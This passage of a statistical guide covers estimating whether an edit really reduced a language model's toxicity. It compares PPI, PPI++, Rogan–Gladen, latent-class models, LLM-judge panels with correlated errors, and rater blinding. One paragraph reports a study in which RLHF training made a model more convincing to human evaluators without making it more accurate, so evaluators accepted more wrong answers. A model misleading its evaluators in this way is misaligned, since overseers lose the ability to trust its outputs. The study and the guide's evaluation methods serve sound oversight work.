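The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each arm is also valid but can be very imprecise. Chen and colleagues prove that it is less precise than even untuned PPI unless the classifier is perfect. The table shows 95% intervals for the difference between the original and the edited model, calculated with their variance formulas for the running example, with 500 audited and 9,500 unaudited outputs per model.

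| Estimator | Edited: no less toxic, sensitivity halved | Edited: half as toxic, same error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | ±5.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| PPI | ±3.1 points | ±2.4 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.9 points | ±2.2 points |

When the edit has halved the classifier's sensitivity, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because it divides by a J of 0.38. If unaudited outputs are plentiful, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human-label estimate by 1 − R², where R² is the share of the variation in human labels that the classifier's labels predict. Rogan–Gladen multiplies it by (1 − R²)/R². Rogan–Gladen therefore improves on human labels alone only if R² exceeds one half, as it does for the original model (0.62) but not for the edited one (0.24).

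Chen and colleagues found the same ranking of methods in real data. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons each from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and had two language models judge the same answers. They treated a random 10% of the human choices as known and estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4. Over 1,000 random splits, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range.

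The judges may not have saved much labour. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply an R² of about 0.2 at best, so even the better judge could make the interval only about a tenth narrower than it would be with human labels alone.

### Audits with unequal sampling

The formulas so far assume a simple random audit. If people read flagged outputs at a higher rate, the correction needs the sampling weights from the previous section. Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023 for social scientists who label text automatically, builds these weights into an adjusted label for every output:

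adjusted label = classifier label + (human label − classifier label) / probability of selection.

Unaudited outputs keep the classifier's label. In the previous section's audit of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs from the edited model, each flagged output represented 5.8 outputs and each unflagged one represented 94.2. The 31 false alarms each get an adjusted label of 1 − 5.8 = −4.8, and the 6 missed toxic outputs each get 94.2. The adjusted labels of all 10,000 outputs add up to 965, which gives an estimated toxicity rate of 9.7%.

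This matches the weighted estimate because the team had already stratified the outputs by the classifier's flags. The classifier's labels add information when the sampling depended on something else, such as the source of the prompt. Analysts can also use the adjusted labels as the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether an edit works equally well across dialects. The method requires the team to know the selection probabilities, but it doesn't require a correct model of the classifier's errors.

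### Regression with an error model

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, show that uncorrected toxicity labels can bias a regression. They used Perspective to score 448,000 comments from news sites, for which Jigsaw had published human labels of toxicity and of whether the commenter disclosed an identity such as race. Perspective's accuracy was 92% and its F1 was 0.79, which most researchers would consider good.

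Perspective wrongly flagged comments more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation between its errors and disclosure was only 0.12. TeBlunthuis and colleagues predicted toxicity from a comment's number of likes, identity disclosure and the interaction of the two. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic when they used Perspective's labels, but they detected no association when they used the human labels. Sampling error is very small with so many comments, so even a slight distortion can look like a real association. In a second regression, which predicted identity disclosure, Perspective's errors instead hid a direct association with likes.

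Like the arm in a detoxification study, identity disclosure is a known feature of the text on which the classifier's error rate depends. Researchers rarely correct for such errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify text and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

Their own correction, maximum-likelihood adjustment, combines a model of the outcome with a model of the classifier's errors. For two language models it would work as follows:

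1. The main model gives the probability p that an output is toxic, depending on the arm and any other features of interest.
2. The error model gives the probability that the classifier flags an output, depending on its true label, the arm and the same features.
3. For an audited output, the analyst knows both labels and multiplies the probability of the human label by the probability of the classifier's label given the human one.
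4. For an unaudited output, the true label is unknown, so the analyst adds up the two possibilities. A flagged output contributes Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p), which is the formula for the measured share.
5. A computer finds the values that make all the observed labels jointly most probable.

If the arm is the only feature and the error model includes it, this is the maximum-likelihood estimator that Chen and colleagues analysed, which is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Leaving the arm out of the error model means assuming again that error rates are equal across arms.

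TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested four corrections on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 observations, of which people had labelled 100 to 400. In the scenario closest to detoxification, a classifier with 73% accuracy measured the outcome, and its errors were correlated with one of the predictors. Only maximum-likelihood adjustment approached the true value as the data grew, and it was much more precise than human labels alone only in the larger datasets. The other three corrections failed for different reasons:

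- **Multiple imputation** fills in the missing human labels several times from a predictive model. The version they tested assumes that the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, which yes-or-no labels cannot do.
- **Pseudo-likelihood** uses the classifier's overall error rates. It therefore ignores differences between groups, and it also treats the rates as exact.
- **Regression calibration**, in a version based on the generalised method of moments, corrects errors in a predictor. TeBlunthuis and colleagues left it out of this scenario because it isn't designed for errors in the outcome.

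Maximum-likelihood adjustment needs a correct error model. If the classifier raises more false alarms on one dialect and the error model includes only the arm, a comparison between dialects will still be biased. The method's intervals were also inaccurate when there were few human labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that the human labels contain no errors, and all the other methods in this section rely on the same assumption.

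### How many labels the classifier can save

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased correction can reduce the number of reference labels needed by more than half if the judge agrees with those labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. This holds however many outputs the judge labels. The proof covers safety tests, in which success means giving a safe response.

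For toxicity, the condition requires the classifier to mislabel at least as many outputs as are toxic. Subtracting the toxic outputs it misses from both counts leaves at least as many false alarms as detected toxic outputs, so at most half of the flagged outputs are toxic.

The limit then follows from a short calculation. For yes-or-no labels,

R² = J × (toxic share among flagged − toxic share among unflagged).

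Because J is at most 1, a classifier that does better than chance has an R² no higher than its positive predictive value (PPV). If PPV is at most one half, so is R². As in Kim's formula, the team then still needs at least a fraction 1 − R² of the human labels, or at least half.

The table shows how the saving shrinks as toxicity becomes rarer, for a classifier whose sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.98.

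| Truly toxic | PPV | R² | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.52 | 48% |
| 2% | 45% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 1% | 29% | 0.22 | 78% |

A successful edit makes the classifier less useful for measuring how well the edit worked, even if the classifier's error rates don't change. Once the classifier's positive predictive value falls below one half, untuned prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen estimator with separate error rates are both less precise than human labels alone.

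High agreement between a classifier and human labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 1% of outputs are toxic, a program that flags a random 1% of all outputs matches human labels 98% of the time and gives the correct total on average. But its flags contain no information about which outputs are toxic, so R² is 0 and the team needs as many human labels as it would without the program.

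In experiments with two general benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found label savings of more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Toxicity classifiers already produce a score, so a team that applies a threshold to it before combining it with the audit labels discards useful information. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a flexible curve relating the automatic rating to the human one gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship was not linear. Dorner and colleagues also note that larger savings are possible where judging an output is much easier than producing a good one. That may often be true of open abuse, but less often of veiled abuse.

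The savings are usually smaller still when people audit both models' outputs for the same prompts. Li derives a formula for this case, on the assumption that error rates are equal and both arms are equally variable:

paired gain = single-model gain × (1 − r) / (1 − rₑ).

The gain is 1/(1 − R²) − 1. Here r is the correlation between the two models' true outcomes across prompts, and rₑ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on the two models. Two versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, so r is often high. When it is, pairing already removes much of the variation that the classifier could explain.

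In the previous section's paired example, each model is toxic on 10% of prompts and both are toxic on the same 8%, so the correlation r between their toxicity is 0.78. If the classifier's errors on the two models are unrelated, adding its scores reduces the audit labels needed to estimate the difference between the models by 27%, compared with 62% for a single model's toxic share. With 500 audited pairs and classifier labels for 10,000 pairs, this still narrows the interval for the difference from ±1.8 to ±1.5 percentage points.

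Li simulated paired audits of 80 tasks with real judges. The figures are the average total widths of the 95% intervals.

| Agents | Reference labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 14.9 points | 19.8 points | 14.2 points |
| Web-browsing agents | 15.8 points | 17.6 points | 13.8 points |

PPI++ narrowed the intervals by 5% for coding agents, equivalent to saving about 9% of the labels, and by 13% for web-browsing agents. Untuned PPI widened them in both cases. The judges of the coding agents were weak, so a good toxicity classifier could save more labels. The PPI++ intervals for the coding agents were somewhat too narrow in small audits, containing the true difference 89.5% of the time with 20 tasks, compared with 94.4% with 160.

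When J is close to zero, even PPI++ can't correct for an unlucky sample. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points. Fiedler computed PPI++ intervals for two judges, each with two numbers of labels, and three of the four intervals lay entirely above the true lead. With Mistral Large as the judge and the larger number of labels, PPI++ estimated a lead of 14.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 19.5.

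These misses are not independent, because all four intervals came from one random split of the questions. Judging by Fiedler's figures, Gemma 3 led by about 13 points on the labelled third and 4.8 points on the rest. A good judge would have revealed much of that imbalance, but these judges could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, so PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled questions. In Fiedler's simulations, which repeated the sampling many times, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should. The biology result therefore points more to an unrepresentative sample than to a flaw in the method.

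### Choosing an estimator

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing the human labels first, because they may already answer the question. If adding classifier scores reduces the number of labels needed by only a tenth, it may not justify a more complicated analysis. If the interval from the human labels alone is too wide, the choice of method for combining them with the scores depends on how the outputs were sampled and what the team wants to estimate.

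| Audit | Suitable estimator |
|---|---|
| Random sample from each arm, with very few toxic outputs | Difference in human labels, with an interval designed for small counts |
| Random sample from each arm, with enough toxic outputs to tune λ | PPI++, tuned separately in each arm |
| Both models' outputs for each sampled prompt | PPI++ applied to the differences within pairs |
| Unequal but known selection probabilities | Weighted human labels or design-based supervised learning |
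| Regression on several features of the prompt or output | Design-based supervised learning, or maximum-likelihood adjustment if the team can defend its error model |
| Labels from the original model only | None of these; the reused Rogan–Gladen correction requires unchanged error rates |

The team should choose the estimator in advance, along with the sampling rule. Human labels alone and PPI++ both give valid estimates, but the two will differ by chance, so a team that computes both and reports the larger reduction will overstate the effect.

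## When do independent raters help, and when do they share the error?

The estimators in the previous section treat the audit labels as correct. Raters make mistakes too, and if they miss the same outputs that the classifier misses, an audit will confirm an improvement that never happened. The usual advice is to find independent raters, but a rater can be independent in several ways:

- **Independence from the edit.** The rater had no part in making the edit. It did not select training text, give reward, set the edit's strength or filter outputs.
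- **Independence from knowledge of the arm (blinding).** The rater does not know which model wrote an output.
- **Independence of errors.** Among outputs with the same true label, one rater's mistakes say nothing about another's.

A rater that had no part in the edit and doesn't know which arm a text came from can still share the classifier's errors. In the example from the joint-detection formula, a second classifier that is new to the project and sees only the text can miss most of the toxic text that a filter let through, if both are bad at detecting insinuations.

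### Language models that judge language models

Many teams now use a language model as the second rater. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. They measured similarity with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, and chance agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce. Two models that often choose the same wrong answer therefore score high.

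Nine judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without seeing the answer key. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models are also more similar to good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% against 41%).

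Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In one example, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer, with no known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

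Shared errors about toxicity are only loosely analogous to shared errors about facts. A judge model that has learned a falsehood will accept an answer that repeats it, but a model can write an insult and still classify it as toxic when used as a judge. For toxicity, the closer risk is that judges rely on the same cues to detect toxic text, and that an edit leads the model to produce toxic text without those cues.

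A judge may also prefer its own outputs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers to each. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them higher than the other seven models did on average. The mean difference was 1.22 places, and the difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.94.

Blinding the judges did not prevent self-preference. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places when the judges did not know who had written the answers and 1.15 when they did. The judges must have been responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it gave. A judge may recognise its own writing even when the name is hidden, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger for outputs that a judge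 recognised as its own.

Researchers dispute how much of this is favouritism. Ansari and colleagues had no completed physician ratings to show whether a model or its peers ranked the answer correctly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test must compare how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

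In a comparison of an original model with its edited version, the cause of a judge's bias matters less than whether the bias is the same for both. Both versions come from the same model family, so a judge's bias toward that family may largely cancel out. It won't cancel out if developers fine-tuned the edited model on text that the judge or a closely related model generated or selected.

### Why a larger panel can make the comparison worse

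A majority vote among a panel of judges becomes more accurate as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven families. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

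For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. The average correlation, φ, gives the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

On the main dataset, MNLI, the correlation φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no panel could be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

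| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if votes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Unanimous votes were also weak evidence, since the judges were wrong on 9% of the MNLI items on which all nine agreed. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the observed results and those predicted for independent judges.

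Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison favors human raters because Kohli drew their labels at random from the same pool that defined the correct labels and treated the raters as interchangeable. The calculation therefore could not detect whether people with a common background make the same mistake on many items.

None of these tasks involved toxicity, but a hypothetical panel of judges shows how a shared weakness would affect a comparison of two models. The panel decides by majority vote. Each judge flags 95% of overt toxicity, 20% of implicit toxicity and 2% of harmless outputs, and the judges err independently within each type. The edit replaces most of the overt toxicity with implicit toxicity, as in the earlier example, and leaves the share of toxic outputs at 10%.

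| Judges | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, edited | Measured share, original | Measured share, edited | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 9.8% | 5.8% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 8.3% | 3.5% | 57% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 8.0% | 2.8% | 65% |

Larger panels measure a larger fall, even though the true fall is zero. A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also discards the insinuations that only one or two judges noticed. If a flag from any one of the nine judges were enough, the measured share would barely differ between the arms (24.7% and 24.0%), but the panel would flag 17% of harmless outputs.

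*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses a similar problem in fact-checking panels, where several judges may accept the same false claim. It checks the riskiest acceptances against evidence. For toxicity, the equivalent is to have people read a sample of the outputs that every judge passed.

A team can also look for judges that make different errors. *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models* (Madhyastha, 2025) compared 17 models and found that the overlap in their errors varied greatly by pair and by task. Overlap measured on another benchmark is therefore a poor guide, and a team should measure overlap on its own audited outputs, separately for each arm. Madhyastha also recommends auditing judges with simple rules that don't use a language model. In the study of misogynistic text described earlier, a list of terms distinguished two models that a toxicity classifier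 could not.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

If raters' errors really are independent, a team can estimate them without any reference labels. Hui and Walter showed how in 1980, for diagnostic tests. Two raters label every output, which gives four possible patterns of flags. The probability of each pattern depends on the raters' error rates and the toxic share p. For instance,

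P(both flag) = Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p).

The four probabilities add up to 1, so one population gives three equations for five unknowns. A second population with a different toxic share adds three equations and only one unknown, for a total of six equations and six unknowns. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it infers a true label that nobody observes.

According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method assumes that prevalence differs between the populations, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the tests err independently given the true disease status. If the two arms of a detoxification study serve as the populations, the second assumption is doubtful because a classifier's accuracy may differ between them. The method also fails if the edit had no effect, because both arms then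 have the same share of toxic outputs and the second set of equations repeats the first.

A third rater removes the need for a second population. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* counts eight possible patterns of results for three tests, which give seven independent pieces of information for estimating seven unknowns. A team could therefore estimate each arm separately and let error rates differ between arms, but it would still have to assume that the raters err independently.

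The table shows what happens when they don't, using the three-rater method on three judges from the invented panel, with enough outputs to make sampling error negligible.

| | Original: true | Original: estimated | Edited: true | Edited: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 10% | 8.2% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

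The method would estimate that toxicity fell by 58% and that all three judges are highly accurate. In fact, toxicity did not fall, and each judge misses 60% of the edited model's toxic outputs. With no outside information, the method treats agreement among the judges as evidence that they are right. The judges agree on overt abuse, so the method equates toxicity with overt abuse and classes most insinuations as harmless. The estimated model also reproduces the observed patterns of flags exactly, so a test of fit would not detect the error.

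Shared false alarms also inflate the judges' apparent accuracy, because a harmless output that all of them flag looks like correctly detected toxicity. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that a general positive correlation between tests would make the method overestimate both sensitivity and specificity.

More complex models allow for correlated errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) simulated five tests on 500 people, with correlated errors in four of the tests. Assuming independence biased the estimates, while allowing for correlation reduced precision only slightly, even when the errors were independent, so the paper recommends allowing for it routinely. But half of the simulated people were ill and one test erred independently of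 the others, and a toxicity audit may have neither advantage. *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, warns of severe bias when the disease is rare and the sample is small. It found that different models could agree and still be unreliable, and recommends collecting some reference labels in such cases.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels of language models. Unless the models' errors are independent, their answers alone cannot determine how common something is. Outside evidence that puts bounds on a model's sensitivity and specificity narrows the true rate to a range, however the models' errors are related.

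### What blinding prevents

Outside evidence usually comes from people, who may expect the edited model's outputs to be better if they know which model wrote them. Clinical researchers have studied this effect by comparing assessors who know which treatment a patient received (unblinded) with assessors who do not (blinded). They summarise it as a ratio of odds ratios, dividing the treatment effect reported by unblinded assessors by the effect reported by blinded ones. A value below 1 means unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit.

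For subjective outcomes, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, report a ratio of 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96. That figure comes from a single study. A later review, by Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, is more cautious:

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
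|---|---|---|
| Between trials with and without blinded assessors | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| The same, adjusted for other features of the trials (one study) | 1.04 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Within trials | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

Trials that don't blind their assessors may have other weaknesses, which could explain why the difference between trials disappeared after adjustment. Comparisons within the same trial avoid most of this problem, and Pitre and colleagues rate them as the most certain of the three.

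If 10% of outputs were toxic in both arms, the edited model's share would appear to be 8.7% with a ratio of 0.86 and 6.6% with a ratio of 0.64. An effect in this range is plausible because toxicity is a matter of judgement, but nobody has measured it for audits of language models.

Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 open trials, in which at least some patients or staff knew the treatment, and in which someone had to assess the main outcome. Only 26% of these trials stated that the assessment was blinded. The figure was 71% for trials whose assessors had no other involvement with the patients. Auditors of language models have an easier task, because they can separate a text from its source completely. A team could blind an audit as follows:

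1. Recruit raters who did not work on the edit, and don't tell them what result the team hopes for.
2. Give each output a random code, and remove model names, timestamps and formatting that differs between the arms.
3. Mix both arms in one queue in random order, so that no batch comes from a single model. If raters compare two outputs side by side, randomise which one appears first.
4. Hide the classifier's scores. They may not reveal the arm, but a rater who sees a low score may be readier to pass the output, which makes the rater's errors resemble the classifier's.
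5. Keep the codes from whoever analyses the labels until the analysis is fixed.

The text itself may still reveal which arm it came from. An edited model may apologise more, avoid certain subjects, repeat a word or become incoherent, and a rater who has read fifty outputs may learn the pattern. Kahan and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where patients and physicians can guess the treatment from its side effects. They add that researchers rarely test whether this has happened.

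A toxicity audit can run this test with little extra work by asking raters, after labelling, to guess which model wrote each output. Raters can guess better than chance because the edit worked and they assume that toxic outputs come from the original model, so the team should check the guesses on outputs that raters labelled harmless. If raters can still tell the two models apart on those, the style of the outputs is revealing their source. Rewriting the outputs to disguise their style could change how toxic they are. It is safer to add outputs from unrelated models, some polite and some blunt, so that a courteous tone no longer identifies the edited model.

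Blinding removes the effect of raters' expectations, but it doesn't correct a rater who takes courtesy as a sign of harmlessness. That rater will miss polite insults from either model. If polite insults make up a larger share of the edited model's toxic output, the rater's sensitivity will be lower in the edited arm even under perfect blinding.

### When the human label is wrong

Suppose blinded human raters detect 95% of overt toxicity and half of implicit toxicity, with no false alarms, while the classifier catches only 20% of the implicit kind. For the edit that replaces overt with implicit toxicity, the raters would put the toxic share at 8.6% before the edit and 6.2% after it, a false fall of 28% compared with the classifier's 41%. A larger audit would only narrow the interval around this wrong estimate, and PPI would converge on the same 28%, because it corrects the classifier towards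 the human labels.

The raters' errors also make the classifier's sensitivity on the edited model's outputs appear to be 0.51, when it is really 0.40. The raters miss many of the same toxic outputs as the classifier, so those outputs aren't counted as classifier errors.

Errors that are independent of the classifier's have the opposite effect. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive

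apparent sensitivity = Se − (1 − p)(1 − raters' specificity) × J / (share that the raters label toxic),

where Se and J belong to the classifier. Take the running example's classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and raters with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.98. When 10% of outputs are toxic, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 0.66. When 1% are toxic, it appears to be 0.25, because most of the outputs that the raters label toxic are then their own false alarms, and the classifier rightly leaves nearly all of those unflagged. An edit that cut toxicity from 10% to 1% would therefore seem to have ruined the classifier, although neither the classifier's error rates nor the raters' had changed. Before a team reports a drop in sensitivity, it should have someone check the "toxic" outputs that the classifier missed.

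Calling these labels errors assumes that each output has a true label, which is debatable for toxicity. Agreement among raters is often modest (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in the study by Welbl and colleagues). Some of the disagreement comes from haste or confusion, but some reflects real differences in how people react, and Perspective defines toxicity partly by those reactions. On that view, the quantity to estimate is the share of a stated population that would find an output toxic, and a majority vote records only whether that share exceeds half. If an edit changes outputs that six in ten people find toxic into outputs that four in ten find toxic, a majority vote labels none of the edited outputs toxic, even though the average rating falls by only a third.

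The choice of raters affects the result. Some raters mistake African-American English for toxicity, like the crowdworkers Xu and colleagues described. If an edit makes a model avoid the dialect, these raters will wrongly flag fewer of the edited model's outputs and report an improvement. Raters who don't know a coded insult will miss it in both models' outputs, which matters most if the edit left coded insults behind.

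Training can exploit human errors as well as a classifier's. Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. After this training, evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers as correct more often, so their false-positive rate rose. The model had become more convincing without becoming correspondingly more accurate. In a toxicity audit, where a positive label means "toxic", the equivalent would be a fall in the raters' sensitivity. The study's tasks did not involve toxicity, so whether people become worse at spotting a detoxified model's remaining toxicity is still untested.

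The result matters for audits because developers often detoxify a model by training it on people's preferences. Even if an audit team uses entirely new, blinded raters, those raters may miss what the training raters missed. The risk is greatest when both groups come from the same crowdworking platform and follow the same instructions.

### Choosing raters and settling disagreements

**Several raters per output.** Extra raters correct random slips. If each of three raters independently catches 85% of toxic outputs, a majority vote catches 94%. But if each independently catches only 40% of the veiled insults, a majority vote catches 35%. A team should therefore keep the individual labels and report their average as well as the majority verdict. If the team only needs to estimate the share of outputs that are toxic, spending a fixed budget on labeling more outputs often helps more than adding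 labels to the same ones. Some outputs still need more than one rater so that the team can measure disagreement.

Many teams have an expert adjudicate an output only when the classifier and the rater disagree, which medical researchers call discrepant analysis. Subtil and colleagues found that it can outperform the alternatives in some settings, but note that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. The classifier's results affect the reference labels used to evaluate it, and the expert never reviews a toxic output that both the classifier and the rater missed.

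In the example with human raters who catch half of the implicit toxicity, the classifier and the rater both miss 82 of the original model's 1,000 toxic outputs and 294 of the edited model's. Even if a perfect expert settled every disagreement, the measured toxic shares would be 9.2% and 7.1%, a spurious drop of 23%. To correct this, the expert can also read a random sample of the outputs on which the classifier and rater agree, especially those both judged non-toxic, and weight the results to account for each output's probability of selection.

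Raters help most when they notice different things, so a panel should include people who know the dialects in the outputs and people from the groups that the remaining hostility targets. This diversity achieves little if a majority vote decides the label, because when only one rater in five recognises an insinuation, the other four outvote that rater.

**Results by rater group.** Suppose four fifths of the raters are in a group that sees toxicity fall from 10% to 5%, and the rest are in a group that sees it fall from 10% to 9%. The pooled result is a fall to 5.8%, which matches neither group's ratings. It is better for both groups to rate the same outputs, because dividing the outputs between them would give the smaller group a very wide interval. If the groups disagree about how much the edit helped, the outputs they rate differently will often show why.

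**Outputs with known labels.** A team can test its raters by mixing in outputs that specialists with the full context have already labelled for toxicity, including hostile ones in the edited model's polite style. If the raters flag 62 of 100 such toxic outputs, their sensitivity is between about 0.52 and 0.71. If they also raise no false alarms, the 6.2% toxic share they found in the edited arm implies a true share of roughly 9% to 12%, before allowing for sampling error in the 6.2%. That range includes the original model's 10%, so the apparent improvement is no longer established. This is another case of transported calibration, so it works only if the test outputs are as hard to recognise as the ones the edited model produces.
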